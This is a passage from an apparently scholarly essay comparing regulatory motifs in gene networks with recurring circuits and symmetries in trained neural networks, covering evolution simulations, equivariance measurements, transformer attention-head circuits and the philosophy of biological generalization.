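Alon argues for selection by pointing out that a mutation in one letter of the DNA where a transcription factor binds can be enough to break a connection. Since mutations never stop, a connection that does nothing for the cell should eventually disappear. The connections that biologists find today would mostly be the ones that selection has preserved.

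But mutation also creates connections. Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019), in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*, estimated how often this happens in a model with numbers taken mostly from yeast. A factor in the model recognises eight letters of DNA and still binds weakly if two of them are wrong. The DNA that controls a gene offers 137 positions in each of two directions, so the expected number of these weak sites for any one factor is

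137 × 2 × 28 × 0.25⁶ × 0.75² ≈ 1

where 28 is the number of ways to choose the two wrong letters. Sites with only one wrong letter are about ten times rarer. On a map that included the weak sites, a given factor would act on about 63 per cent of genes by chance, and any two factors and a target, taken in order, would form a feed-forward loop about a quarter of the time. On a map of the one-mismatch sites alone, this would happen less than once in a thousand. The argument from mutation is therefore good for strong connections, which chance rarely replaces, and poor for weak ones.

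Gene duplication is the main rival explanation for strong connections. A duplicate gene starts with the same regulators and the same targets as the original, so copying one gene can add several arrows at once:

- If C is at the bottom of a feed-forward loop, duplicating C creates a second loop with the same A and B.
- If a factor acts on two targets, duplicating the factor creates a bi-fan.
- If a factor acts on itself and on a target, its two copies act on each other and on the target. Losing one of the arrows between the copies leaves a feed-forward loop.

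Duplication could thus turn one useful loop into many, but could also create loops that were never useful. Xiong and colleagues cite evidence that duplication enriches networks for feed-forward loops in general, though nobody had yet shown this for the coherent loop with three activating arrows. Chance also matters, because in a small population a useless or even slightly harmful mutation can spread through random changes in its frequency, called genetic drift. Evolutionary biologists had for years criticised explanations of motifs by their usefulness because nobody had tested them against a realistic model of evolution without the supposed benefit.

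Some explanations fall between selection for one function and pure by-product. Widder, Solé and Macía (2012), in *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks*, calculated how likely each type of feed-forward loop is to implement each of its possible functions. The peakedness of this distribution correlated well with how common the type is in nature. A loop might therefore be common partly because of the range of functions it can evolve to perform.

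Computer simulations can show whether selection can produce motifs. Burda and colleagues evolved gene networks for functions chosen in advance, including a daily rhythm and several stable states. According to Gorochowski and colleagues, the motifs that evolved for simple functions each had an identifiable role, while those that evolved for more complex functions could be understood only as part of the whole network.

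### Evolving networks with and without false signals

Xiong and colleagues tested the usual explanation for the coherent loop, that it evolved so that cells would ignore brief false signals. In their simulation, a network could respond to a signal by making a protein. The protein helped the cell in an environment where the signal lasted, and harmed it in one where the signal lasted only ten minutes. Mutations could change binding sites, alter how fast proteins formed and broke down, and duplicate or delete genes. The simulation also included the random bursts in which real genes produce protein.

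In the easiest version, the signal could act on the protein's gene directly, so the network needed only one more factor and an AND gate. The runs fell into two groups separated by a gap in fitness, and loops with an AND gate were frequent only in the 25 fitter runs. Adding a binding site that broke the AND gate made the evolved networks respond slightly better to real signals but much worse to false ones, and lowered their overall fitness.

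They then repeated the simulation with no selection, with no false signals, and with false signals that did no harm. Loops with an AND gate evolved much less often in all three cases. The loops that appeared mostly lacked an AND gate and disappeared when the researchers ignored weak binding sites. These simulations are a better comparison than a shuffled network, because the same mutations and duplications occur with and without the supposed benefit.

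In a harder version, the signal could reach the target gene only through other factors. Among the 30 fittest of 238 runs, 18 evolved the feed-forward loop with an AND gate, but 26 evolved a pattern that Xiong and colleagues call a diamond, so at least 14 evolved both. The diamond has the same wiring as the bi-parallel, in which the signal acts on two factors that both act on the target gene.

A diamond can ignore a brief signal if one of its two factors responds more slowly than the other. Suppose the factors have half-lives of 5 and 30 minutes, and the target gene needs both to reach half their steady levels. After a ten-minute signal, the fast factor has passed its threshold but the slow one is at only 21 per cent, so the gene stays off. A lasting signal turns the gene on after 30 minutes. When that signal stops, the fast factor falls below its threshold within 5 minutes and the gene turns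 off. The diamond therefore behaves like a feed-forward loop with an AND gate, even though it has no arrow between the two factors.

When there were no false signals from outside, diamonds evolved even more often, but feed-forward loops with an AND gate did not evolve outside diamonds. Xiong and colleagues suggest that diamonds protect the cell from its own noise. In a diamond, both factors have to come on by accident separately, whereas in a loop an accidental burst of one factor can switch on the other. A loop also responds more slowly to real signals.

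Diamonds are not over-represented in the gene networks of bacteria and yeast, which seems to count against the simulation. Xiong and colleagues reply that real external signals are not transcription factors, so a map of transcription factors leaves out the top of the diamond. If the diamond's two factors are also connected to each other, omitting the signal leaves a feed-forward loop.

In an earlier simulation by another group, which also allowed proteins to act on each other directly, the feed-forward loop did not evolve under selection for a delayed response. Two other designs did better, even when the researchers imposed the loop's wiring. Xiong and colleagues point out that one of these designs is essentially a feed-forward loop whose middle gene also activates itself. The other needs a protein that the cell makes constantly, and the simulation did not penalise this.

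The study by Xiong and colleagues is good evidence that selection can produce the coherent loop and that mutation alone rarely produces it with an AND gate, but it doesn't establish that the loops in *E. coli* evolved to ignore false signals. The 2002 count also grouped loops with AND gates and OR gates together, so it includes both the kind that selection favoured in the simulation and the kind that appeared without selection.

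### What symmetry requires of the weights

A pattern in a trained network can come from the data, the architecture, or the learning rule (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Researchers can often distinguish these sources by changing one and retraining the network. But some patterns follow from the function the network computes, regardless of how it learned that function.

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, if a network is invariant to a group, its weights must match the group's Fourier transform. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a square. A network is invariant to the group if none of these transformations changes its output. The group's Fourier transform breaks a signal down into waves.

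The simplest case is a single neuron with d inputs arranged in a circle. Its weights w₀, w₁, and so on are complex numbers, and its output depends only on the size of the weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose that shifting every input by one place never changes the output. Shifting the inputs has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights must describe the same neuron. Two sets of weights describe the same neuron only if one is the other multiplied by a number u of size 1. Each weight is therefore u times the one before it:

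w_(k+1) = u · w_k

After d steps this returns to the first weight, so u^d = 1. That leaves only d possible values of u, and the weights are

w_k = w₀ · e^(2πimk/d)

for some whole number m. This is a wave that completes m cycles around the circle. With four inputs and m = 1, the weights are 1, i, −1 and −i. Shifting the inputs multiplies the sum by i, which leaves its size unchanged.

If a layer has d such neurons and their weight vectors are all at right angles to each other, each frequency must occur exactly once, which gives the full Fourier transform. For groups in which the order of two transformations matters, the waves are made of matrices instead of numbers. Marchetti and colleagues also trained small networks to give the same output for transformed copies of a signal, and added a penalty that pushed the weight vectors towards right angles. From the trained weights, they recovered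 the complete table of how the transformations combine for three groups of six or eight elements.

Ordinary networks don't meet several of these conditions. Their weights are real numbers, so u could only be 1 or −1, and a single neuron would need constant or alternating weights. Two real neurons can avoid this limit together, with cosine weights in one and sine weights in the other, if a later layer adds their squares. Ordinary networks are also only approximately invariant at best, and their weight vectors don't have to be at right angles. In deep networks, the theorem covers only the first layer. Marchetti and colleagues did not know whether it could extend to attention. Their theory also doesn't cover waves that fade out over a small patch, like the edge filters in the first layer of InceptionV1, although such filters are perhaps the most common example of what they wanted to explain.

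A more recent theorem is closer to the families of rotated and mirrored features in InceptionV1, because it concerns equivariance and applies to every layer. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that is equivariant as a whole, such as one whose output is mirrored when the image is mirrored. Mirroring all of this network's first-layer filters, with a matching change in the last layer, leaves its function unchanged. If two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only in the order of the neurons, then mirroring the filters must amount to reordering them. Each filter is therefore its own mirror image or has a mirrored partner in the same layer, and later layers have a matching symmetry.

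The assumption about reordering is called identifiability. Mathematicians have proved versions of it for some activation functions, such as tanh, for which a neuron can also change sign. It remains an open problem for deep networks with ReLU. One difficulty is that

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

so a pair of neurons can pass a signal on unchanged, which gives the network more ways to compute the same function. The theorem doesn't cover skip connections either. InceptionV1 uses ReLU and language models have skip connections, so the result doesn't strictly apply to the networks in which researchers have found most circuit motifs.

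Shahverdi and colleagues also trained small networks on tiny photographs. In the second half of training, they penalized the networks for treating an image and its mirror image inconsistently. They then fitted a linear map to predict the first layer's activity on a mirrored image from its activity on the original. For a classifier with tanh, the typical error was 8 per cent for mirrored images and 48 per cent for upside-down images, which the penalty did not cover. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the errors were 19 and 56 per cent. The GELU error for mirrored images fell to 6 per cent after the next set of weights, as we would expect if pairs of neurons were passing signals through unchanged.

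If the theorem does apply to networks like InceptionV1, their mirrored filters let them treat mirrored images consistently, and this consistency is what helps them. Asking whether a mirrored filter is useful or a by-product may then be the wrong question. But the theorem only describes networks that are already equivariant, and doesn't explain how training would produce one.

### How much equivariance networks learn

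Measuring equivariance inside a network is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the hidden features should change when the image rotates. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid this by comparing images with each other. Let K_ij be the similarity of a layer's activity on images i and j, and K′_ij the similarity after both images have rotated. With averages subtracted, their score is

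Σ K_ij K′_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ K′_ij²)

If rotating the images only rotates the layer's activity in its own space, the similarities do not change and the score is 1. A lower score rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a score of 1 does not prove it.

In one test, the networks received sets of points that could rotate in a plane. The score fell short of 1 by 0.460 in an untrained network. Ordinary training reduced the shortfall to 0.042, and training with augmentation, which adds rotated copies of the data, reduced it to 0.009. Schlesinger and colleagues then trained several kinds of network on six tasks. Augmentation increased equivariance in the last layer on most of the tasks, but not on colouring grey photographs. They think this is because colouring depends more on texture than on position.

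The score barely changes when a layer loses detail. When the researchers discarded some of the positions in a layer, the directly measured equivariance error rose by 62 per cent, but the score stayed at about 0.999.

In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) scored equivariance and invariance separately as a convolutional network trained. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. Equivariance was highest in the early layers, at about 0.95, and fell with depth, while invariance rose. Augmentation increased both scores. In the deeper layers, equivariance was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it. In a vision transformer, equivariance was lower in the early layers, at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 in the middle layers and fell to 0.47 by the last.

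But these scores compare each neuron's activity before and after the transformation to detect changes in position. Schlesinger and colleagues found that the equivariance score drops when a rotation moves activity from one neuron to another, even if no information is lost. This happens in a family of curve detectors. Lin and colleagues rotated images by at most 15 degrees, which limits the problem, but families like these could still account for part of the apparent decline with depth.

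Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, looked for rotated copies directly. For each neuron, they searched the same layer for the neuron whose activity matched best after a rotation of 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They trained a small network on handwritten digits in three ways: with upright digits, with rotated digits where the rotation was irrelevant to the answer, and with rotated digits where the rotation was part of the answer. The early and middle layers had about the same rotation equivariance in all three cases. So the copies don't seem to depend on whether the task involves rotation, perhaps because even upright digits contain strokes at many angles.

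Equivariance was also much higher than invariance in those layers, which Bruintjes and colleagues took to mean that the network learns rotated versions of a feature in different neurons. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the equivariance score takes the best match among 20 neurons, while the invariance score has only one candidate. The equivariance score would therefore tend to be higher even if the filters were random, and measuring an untrained network would show by how much.

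The experiments with image shifts are easier to interpret. Random cropping during training increased equivariance to shifts, while mirroring the images did not. Networks with fewer neurons per layer were more equivariant than wide ones. The researchers take this as a sign that equivariance helps when a network has to represent images efficiently.

Results seem to conflict on which architecture is more equivariant. Bruintjes and colleagues found more equivariance in the intermediate layers of convolutional networks than in those of transformers. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of trained models and found that transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks. Larger and more accurate models also tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture.

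These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Bruintjes and colleagues shifted images by whole pixels and looked inside the networks. Gruver and colleagues measured how the output responds to extremely small shifts, which reveal errors that whole-pixel shifts miss. A grid of pixels can't represent very fine detail, which instead appears as false coarse detail that moves the wrong way when the image moves. ReLUs and downsampling both create this error, so a convolutional network is less equivariant in practice than its design suggests.

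Schlesinger and colleagues criticise the measure that Gruver and colleagues used, because it assumes that features transform in a particular way. In the test with rotating points, the measure ranked a network built to be exactly equivariant below an untrained one. This is a serious problem for comparing hidden layers, but a less serious one for a classifier's output, which we know should stay the same.

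### Weight banding

Weight banding shows more clearly how data and architecture combine to produce a pattern. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 and two other common image networks. Filters with these stripes distinguish top from bottom but largely ignore left and right. AlexNet, an older network, has no such stripes.

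AlexNet also lacks global average pooling, a step that averages each feature over all positions before the network classifies the image. Averaging discards information about where each feature was. Petrov and colleagues suspected that the stripes preserve some of this information, so they built a simpler network that reliably developed stripes and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Result in the simpler network |
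|---|---|
| Turn all the training images by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes in place of horizontal ones |
| Remove the averaging | No stripes |
| Average along each row only, keeping vertical position | Stripes gone from the last layer but clear in the one before it |

The first change shows that the direction of the stripes comes from the data. In photographs, vertical position is informative because the sky is usually above the ground. The second change shows that the stripes depend on the architecture. The three common networks gave the same results, except that VGG19 still had stripes after the researchers removed the pooling step. The row-averaging result also surprised them, because if stripes only protected vertical position from averaging, a network that keeps vertical position should not need them in any layer.

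Removing the averaging also gave the final layer 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted its training images. The networks being compared therefore differ in more than whether position information is available, although AlexNet and the row-averaging experiment make it unlikely that the extra weights alone explain the result.

Banding is a pattern across a whole layer rather than a small circuit, but it illustrates a risk in inferring function from frequency. The stripes seem to be a response to one design choice, averaging, and a network without averaging can recognise objects without them. Someone who studied only networks with averaging might find stripes in all of them and wrongly conclude that recognising objects requires stripes.

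### Repetition without a designer

The learning rule is harder to isolate than the data or the architecture, apart from its starting weights, which can produce a motif profile before any training. But a short argument shows how gradient descent, the usual learning rule, can produce the same filter at several orientations. Take a simple network whose first layer sees the whole image, and suppose that turning every training image by 90 degrees would leave the training set and the correct answers unchanged. Let W be the first-layer filters, gW the same filters after a quarter turn, and L the network's total error, with the later layers held the same. Then L(gW) = L(W). Each step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the slope ∇L, and the symmetry of L gives

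gW − η∇L(gW) = g(W − η∇L(W))

A network that starts with turned filters therefore remains a turned copy of the original throughout training, because the later layers receive the same updates in both networks. Random starting weights favour no orientation, so over many runs a given filter is equally likely to end up in any of the four orientations. A single network will probably contain several orientations, because its many filters start from different weights. Real photographs satisfy the assumption only roughly, and it is more plausible for short edges than for whole scenes. The direction of the stripes in the last layer shows that up and down matter in whole scenes.

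Evolution can also repeat a pattern by duplicating genes and keeping the copies that help or do no harm. Gradient descent has no step that copies one neuron's weights into another, but repeated filters can still arise when many neurons start from different weights and separately converge on versions of the same solution.

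## Do the patterns recur across models, tasks and species?

If separate neurons in one network can converge on the same solution, separate networks might too. Recurrence can mean three things, though, and only the third is evidence about motifs. A feature recurs if two networks both contain, say, a curve detector. A circuit recurs if matching features also connect in matching ways. An abstract pattern recurs if different parts are arranged in the same way, as when an image model merges two views of a dog's head and a language model merges several kinds of harmful request.

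Recurrence is more convincing if someone predicted it. The best evidence would be a correct prediction about one system, based on knowledge of another, that could easily have been wrong, but such tests are rare.

### Features in other models and in mice

In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported that curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors form in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1. A few low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of scenes instead of the usual labelled objects. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared features systematically. Neurons in two models can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing; one might respond to the texture of fur and the other to a dog's body. They wrote that to show that a circuit recurs, researchers would have to find matching features over several layers of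 several models, and then find the same weights between those features.

The OpenAI team also suggested looking in animals. If biologists looked for a feature first discovered in artificial networks and found it in a brain, that would be very strong evidence that features are universal. Curve detectors could not provide this test, because biologists already believed that brains have them. High-low frequency detectors were a better candidate, because the team had not expected to find them and some neuroscientists had suggested that animals might have them too.

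*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026; first reported in a 2023 preprint) describes something similar in mice. The researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex, and trained a convolutional network overnight to predict the responses. They used the network to search through far more images than they could show to a mouse. For each neuron they found the most exciting image, then 20 more that differed from each other as much as possible while still producing at least 85 per cent of the top response in the network. The next day they tested these images on the same neurons. Across 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced about 75 per cent of the response to the most exciting image.

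Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two. They responded to any crop of a certain texture on one side, but only to a fixed pattern on the other. The texture side responded more strongly to finer detail. In photographs that strongly activated these neurons, the boundary between the two sides tended to follow the edges of objects.

This is close to what the neuroscientists had suggested, but not an exact match. The inputs to the InceptionV1 detectors respond to coarse or fine detail and largely ignore orientation, whereas the coarse side of the mouse neurons needs a particular pattern. Nobody had said in advance how close the match had to be. However, Ding and colleagues designed their search to find any kind of invariance, so the result does not depend on someone looking for this feature. The two groups had some contact; Olah and colleagues thank Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote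 the mouse study, for discussing links with neuroscience. This feature is probably the best example so far of one that researchers suspected from artificial networks and then found in an animal.

The mouse study provides less evidence about motifs. Using a map of connections in the visual cortex, Ding and colleagues found that neurons tended to be more invariant than their input neurons. Unioning over cases would produce this trend, because a merged feature responds to more things than any of its inputs does, but many other arrangements would produce it too.

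### One circuit at different sizes and stages of training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved throughout training. They followed models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. One of their four tasks was completing the sentence about Mary and John.

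They first worked out the circuit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model. It has inhibition heads and name mover heads, as in GPT-2 Small. They then measured how much each step mattered in earlier copies and larger models. For the inhibition step, the score was

effect of ablating the inhibition heads' input to the name movers / effect of ablating all earlier heads' input to the name movers

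Scores were generally above 50 per cent once the circuit had formed, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the answer. The scores stayed fairly stable even though individual heads changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over.

A description of one model at one point in training therefore predicted which steps would matter at other points and in models of other sizes, though not which heads would perform them. This is good evidence for a recurring circuit, but a motif would have to recur across different tasks, and all these versions use the same types of head for the same task. The models also share an architecture and training data, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show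 less consistency. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) has since compared circuits for number comparison across model families.

Even on this simple task, the same type of head can have opposite effects in different models. In GPT-2 Small, the negative heads lower the probability of the correct name, so they form an incoherent feed-forward loop with the name movers. In the Pythia models, they mainly lower the probability of the wrong name, which helps. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a similar change in GPT-2 Medium, where the most important head for the task is a negative head that suppresses the repeated name.

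### The same heads in two tasks

Merullo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether GPT-2 Medium uses the name circuit for other tasks. In their second task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

GPT-2 Medium handles both the name task and the colour task in three steps. Some heads detect a repeated word, others use this to direct the mover heads, and the mover heads copy a word to the output. In the second step, the name task uses inhibition heads, which signal what the mover heads should ignore, while the colour task uses "content gatherer" heads, which signal which object the question is about. Of the 32 heads that were important in at least one task, 25 were important in both, four only in the name task and three only in the colour task. Random sets of 29 and 28 heads from the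 model's 384 would share only about two.

Merullo and colleagues then used the name circuit to predict how to fix errors in the colour task. GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three listed colours, but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but attended to right and wrong colours alike. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent.

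The higher accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers made the inhibition heads attend to answers they knew were wrong, and suppressing two of three options will help a model choose the third. The mover heads' behaviour is better evidence, since nobody altered them directly. When the inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads' attention to those colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled, as expected from the name circuit.

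This is the clearest case in language models where knowledge of one task predicted the result of an experiment on another. It mostly involves the same heads in the same model, so it supports reuse of a circuit. The evidence for a motif is that the model follows the same broader sequence in both tasks: it notices a repetition, uses it to direct attention, and copies. The middle step uses different heads and opposite kinds of signal in the two tasks.

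Merullo's two tasks might also share heads because both end with copying a word from the prompt. Similarly, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse of heads between symbolic and natural-language versions of a problem, but notes that both versions require a yes or no. Those shared heads might therefore handle the answer and not the reasoning.

### Consistency and specificity

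Two tasks might also share parts because every task needs them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this with six tasks, including addition, logic and exam questions, in five models. It defines a task's circuit as the units that rank among the most important tenth of the model's units in at least half of 1,000 examples of the task.

They measured two properties. Consistency is the average share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. The specificity gap for task A is

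accuracy lost on A after ablating A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A after ablating another task's circuit

If ablating the circuit for addition costs 60 points on addition, and ablating the other tasks' circuits costs an average of 59, the gap is only 1 point. The researchers used two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP:

| Units | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, RelP |
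|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and blocks of neurons | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Whether a circuit recurs depends heavily on the choice of units. With large units, nearly the same circuit appears in every example of a task, but removing it hurts that task little more than removing another task's circuit would. Circuits of single neurons matter much more to their own task, but most of the neurons change from one example to the next. The 3.9 per cent that appear in half of the examples are still more than chance would produce, since random selection would give none. Sparse-autoencoder features, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

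Whether a circuit recurs also depends on the method used to find it. With large units, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Overlap, measured as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task and was 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

The researchers argue that the overlap Merullo and colleagues reported, 25 heads out of 32, does not show whether the two tasks share an algorithm or just need the same general-purpose parts. This is a fair criticism of the number, since a random set of heads is too weak a comparison. But much of the overlap in the researchers' own study came from blocks of neurons, which made up 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, and noted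 that an existing circuit for comparing years shared almost no heads with the name circuit in GPT-2 Small. Merullo and colleagues' experiment on the inhibition heads doesn't depend on the overlap.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also offers a more hopeful explanation for low specificity, that models develop reusable motifs. This could be true, but shared components are poor evidence for it, because circuits can share many components without sharing a motif. One of the three attention heads that all the tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, so we learn little from it about how the model solves any task. A motif such as unioning over cases could also recur in two circuits with no components in common, for example if it appeared in two different models.

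### Several circuits for one behaviour

Comparing circuits is easier if each network has only one circuit for a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this is true in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 of its subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. For each subnetwork, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

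Larger networks were more ambiguous. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

The ambiguity matters for motifs because different algorithms for the same function can contain different patterns. XOR can be written in two ways:

(l AND NOT r) OR (r AND NOT l)

(l OR r) AND NOT (l AND r)

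XOR can be written as a union of two mutually exclusive cases, like the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1, or as a check that at least one input is present but not both. If both descriptions of a network pass a test, the test cannot establish that the network contains unioning over cases. Méloux and colleagues found that two different XOR algorithms passed the same causal test perfectly in one network. The test changes a step in the algorithm and the matching neurons in the network, then checks that the outputs still agree.

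These are toy networks. Training one on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four functions, so a large model that performs many tasks might have fewer valid interpretations than its size suggests. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Stricter tests would probably exclude some of these circuits, for instance by requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

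Dutta and Gurevych (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia language models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure but carried out the same computation, so a structural difference between two circuits is not enough to show that the models work differently.

A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view, and it seems sensible for comparing models. Two circuits with different components can predict the same response to an intervention, and checking that response is easier than checking whether the circuit diagrams match.

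### Patterns of activity

Recurrent networks provide better evidence for abstract patterns. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) describes motifs that are patterns of activity, not of wiring. All the units in these networks can connect to each other, so counting connections would not reveal these motifs.

Leaving out noise, the activity h of a network changes as

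τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W h + W_in u + b)

where u is the input, W and W_in are weights, b is a constant, τ sets the speed, and σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. A fixed point is a pattern of activity at which dh/dt = 0. If the fixed points form a ring, the network can remember a direction, because its activity stays near whichever point on the ring it reached. A dynamical motif is a set of fixed points, together with the movement of activity around them, that performs a particular computation.

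Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. In one, the network sees a direction, waits, and responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. One part of the input, the rule, says which task to do. To find out whether two tasks share fixed points, the researchers changed the input gradually from one task to the other:

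u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

The relevant fixed points counted as shared if they moved smoothly as α went from 0 to 1, without appearing or disappearing. Several tasks that require remembering a direction shared a ring of fixed points. Tasks that require remembering only which of two categories the direction falls into shared a pair of fixed points.

Recurrence across tasks within one network is closer to reusing a circuit, because the tasks share many of the same units. The comparison between networks is more relevant to motifs. Networks trained under 48 settings, three per setting, grouped the parts of the tasks in similar ways, much more so than untrained networks did. This organisation recurred even though the positions of the fixed points varied and the groups in some networks did not line up with individual units.

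Silencing clusters of units showed that the network relies on these motifs. Silencing one cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response, because the ring no longer rotated to where it could affect the output. Silencing another disrupted opposite responses but barely changed the fixed points for ordinary responses.

The researchers also used the motifs to predict what a network could learn. Remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one combines two skills, so they trained networks on one task that needs memory and another that needs opposite responses. They then kept the existing weights fixed and trained only the rule input for the combined task, which has one weight per unit. These networks learned the combined task about as quickly as networks already trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not been trained on opposite responses learned it much more slowly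 or failed.

This is a stronger test than finding the same motif again, because the list of motifs predicted which training would be sufficient. It also indicated which tasks would be hard to learn this way. Performance on two tasks with unusual motifs was worse than when the whole network was trained, though a third task was easy either way. The main limitation is that the researchers chose tasks with many parts in common, which they suspect is why the networks developed reusable motifs. The results do not show whether networks divide up less orderly problems in the same way, or whether animals' brains do.

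### Loops that arose separately

In gene networks, an abstract pattern recurs when unrelated genes end up with the same wiring. Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, tested whether feed-forward loops in *E. coli* and yeast arose separately or as copies of a few original loops. They treated two loops as related if all three pairs of corresponding genes had similar enough sequences to be duplicates. If n loops fall into C families, an index of common ancestry is

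A = 1 − C/n

It is zero if every loop is unrelated to the others, and close to one if they all come from a single ancestor.

Conant and Wagner counted 11 feed-forward loops in 11 families in *E. coli*, so A was zero. Yeast had 48 loops in 44 families, one with five members and 43 with one, which gives A ≈ 0.08. Because duplicate genes are common in yeast, they compared this value with randomised data, which gave an average of 0.02 and a probability of 0.08 of a value at least as high as the real one. The bi-fans showed no significant common ancestry either. Conant and Wagner concluded that evolution had repeatedly arrived at the same designs, which they regarded as strong evidence that the designs are optimal. They suggested that gene circuits might turn out much the same if evolution ran again.

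The result makes it unlikely that most loops in these organisms are copies of whole loops, which supports selection over duplication. But random mutation would also produce loops with separate origins, so independence alone does not show that a design is useful, let alone optimal. The test for common ancestry is also strict, so a loop would count as independent even if two of its three genes were duplicates from another loop and only the third was new.

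Duplication seems to matter more in humans. *The impact of whole genome duplications on the human gene regulatory networks* (2021) reports that feed-forward loops are strongly enriched for gene pairs that arose from the duplication of an ancestor's entire genome. Loops with pairs from smaller duplications were about as common as the null model predicted. The same wiring can therefore become common through different processes in different species.

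Conant and Wagner compared the ancestry of loops within each organism, not what the loops do. To test directly whether knowledge of loops carries over between species, researchers would start with a function in *E. coli*, such as ignoring a brief loss of glucose, and predict the wiring that a distantly related organism uses for it. They would have to count failed predictions as well as successful ones.

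## Arguments about generality between case and law

To predict how a distant species filters out brief signals, biologists need a claim that holds for more than one organism but not all. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether biology can support such claims. Part of that debate concerns the gene circuits from which interpretability researchers took the word "motif".

### Accidents of evolution

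In 1995 the philosopher John Beatty argued that biology has no laws of its own. His argument, which Green (2015) quotes in *Revisiting generality in the life sciences*, divides all generalizations about living things into two groups. Some belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from them given the starting conditions. The rest are distinctively biological and describe outcomes of evolution that could have been different.

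Claims about motifs divide in the same way. The formula for the delay in a coherent feed-forward loop is mathematics, and it holds for any system, living or not, that accumulates and decays at the assumed rates. The 40 feed-forward loops in *E. coli* are a product of that species' evolutionary history. Biologists want to claim that bacteria use such loops to ignore brief signals, which is contingent because it depends on both the mathematics and the history. In neural networks, training takes the place of evolution. Algebra guarantees that symmetric weights pass equivariance from one layer to the next, but InceptionV1 has roughly symmetric weights because of its data, architecture and training.

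A contingent generalization can still be reliable. Nearly all organisms share one genetic code, which biologists usually explain by common descent rather than by a law forbidding other codes. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell replied to Beatty along these lines, arguing that generalizations differ by degree in how stable they are and how widely they hold. A scientist can use one to predict or explain even if it isn't a law, but needs to know where it holds.

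In sociology, Robert Merton responded to a similar problem by recommending "theories of the middle range", which lie between the working hypotheses of everyday research and a single theory of society. He wanted them to be specific enough to test but broad enough to apply in more than one setting, and people hope for roughly the same from motifs.

### Explaining by organisation

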